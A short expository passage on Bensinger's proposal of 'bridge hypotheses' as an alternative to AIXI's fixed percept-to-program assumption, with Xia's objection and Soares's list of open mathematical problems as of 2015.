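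Bensinger proposes "bridge hypotheses", which are guesses about how an agent's experiences correspond to physical states. AIXI has a single fixed bridge, because it treats its percepts as the output of a program and can't revise that assumption. An agent with bridge hypotheses would look for the simplest world in which its data are likely to arise, instead of the simplest program that could output them.

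Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that this works any better, and Bensinger calls the worry completely reasonable. Soares says the mathematics would need, among other things, a definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm, a way to score predictions when the world can alter the predictor, and a measure of simplicity for possible worlds. In 2015, Soares wrote that it was not yet clear how to approach these problems.
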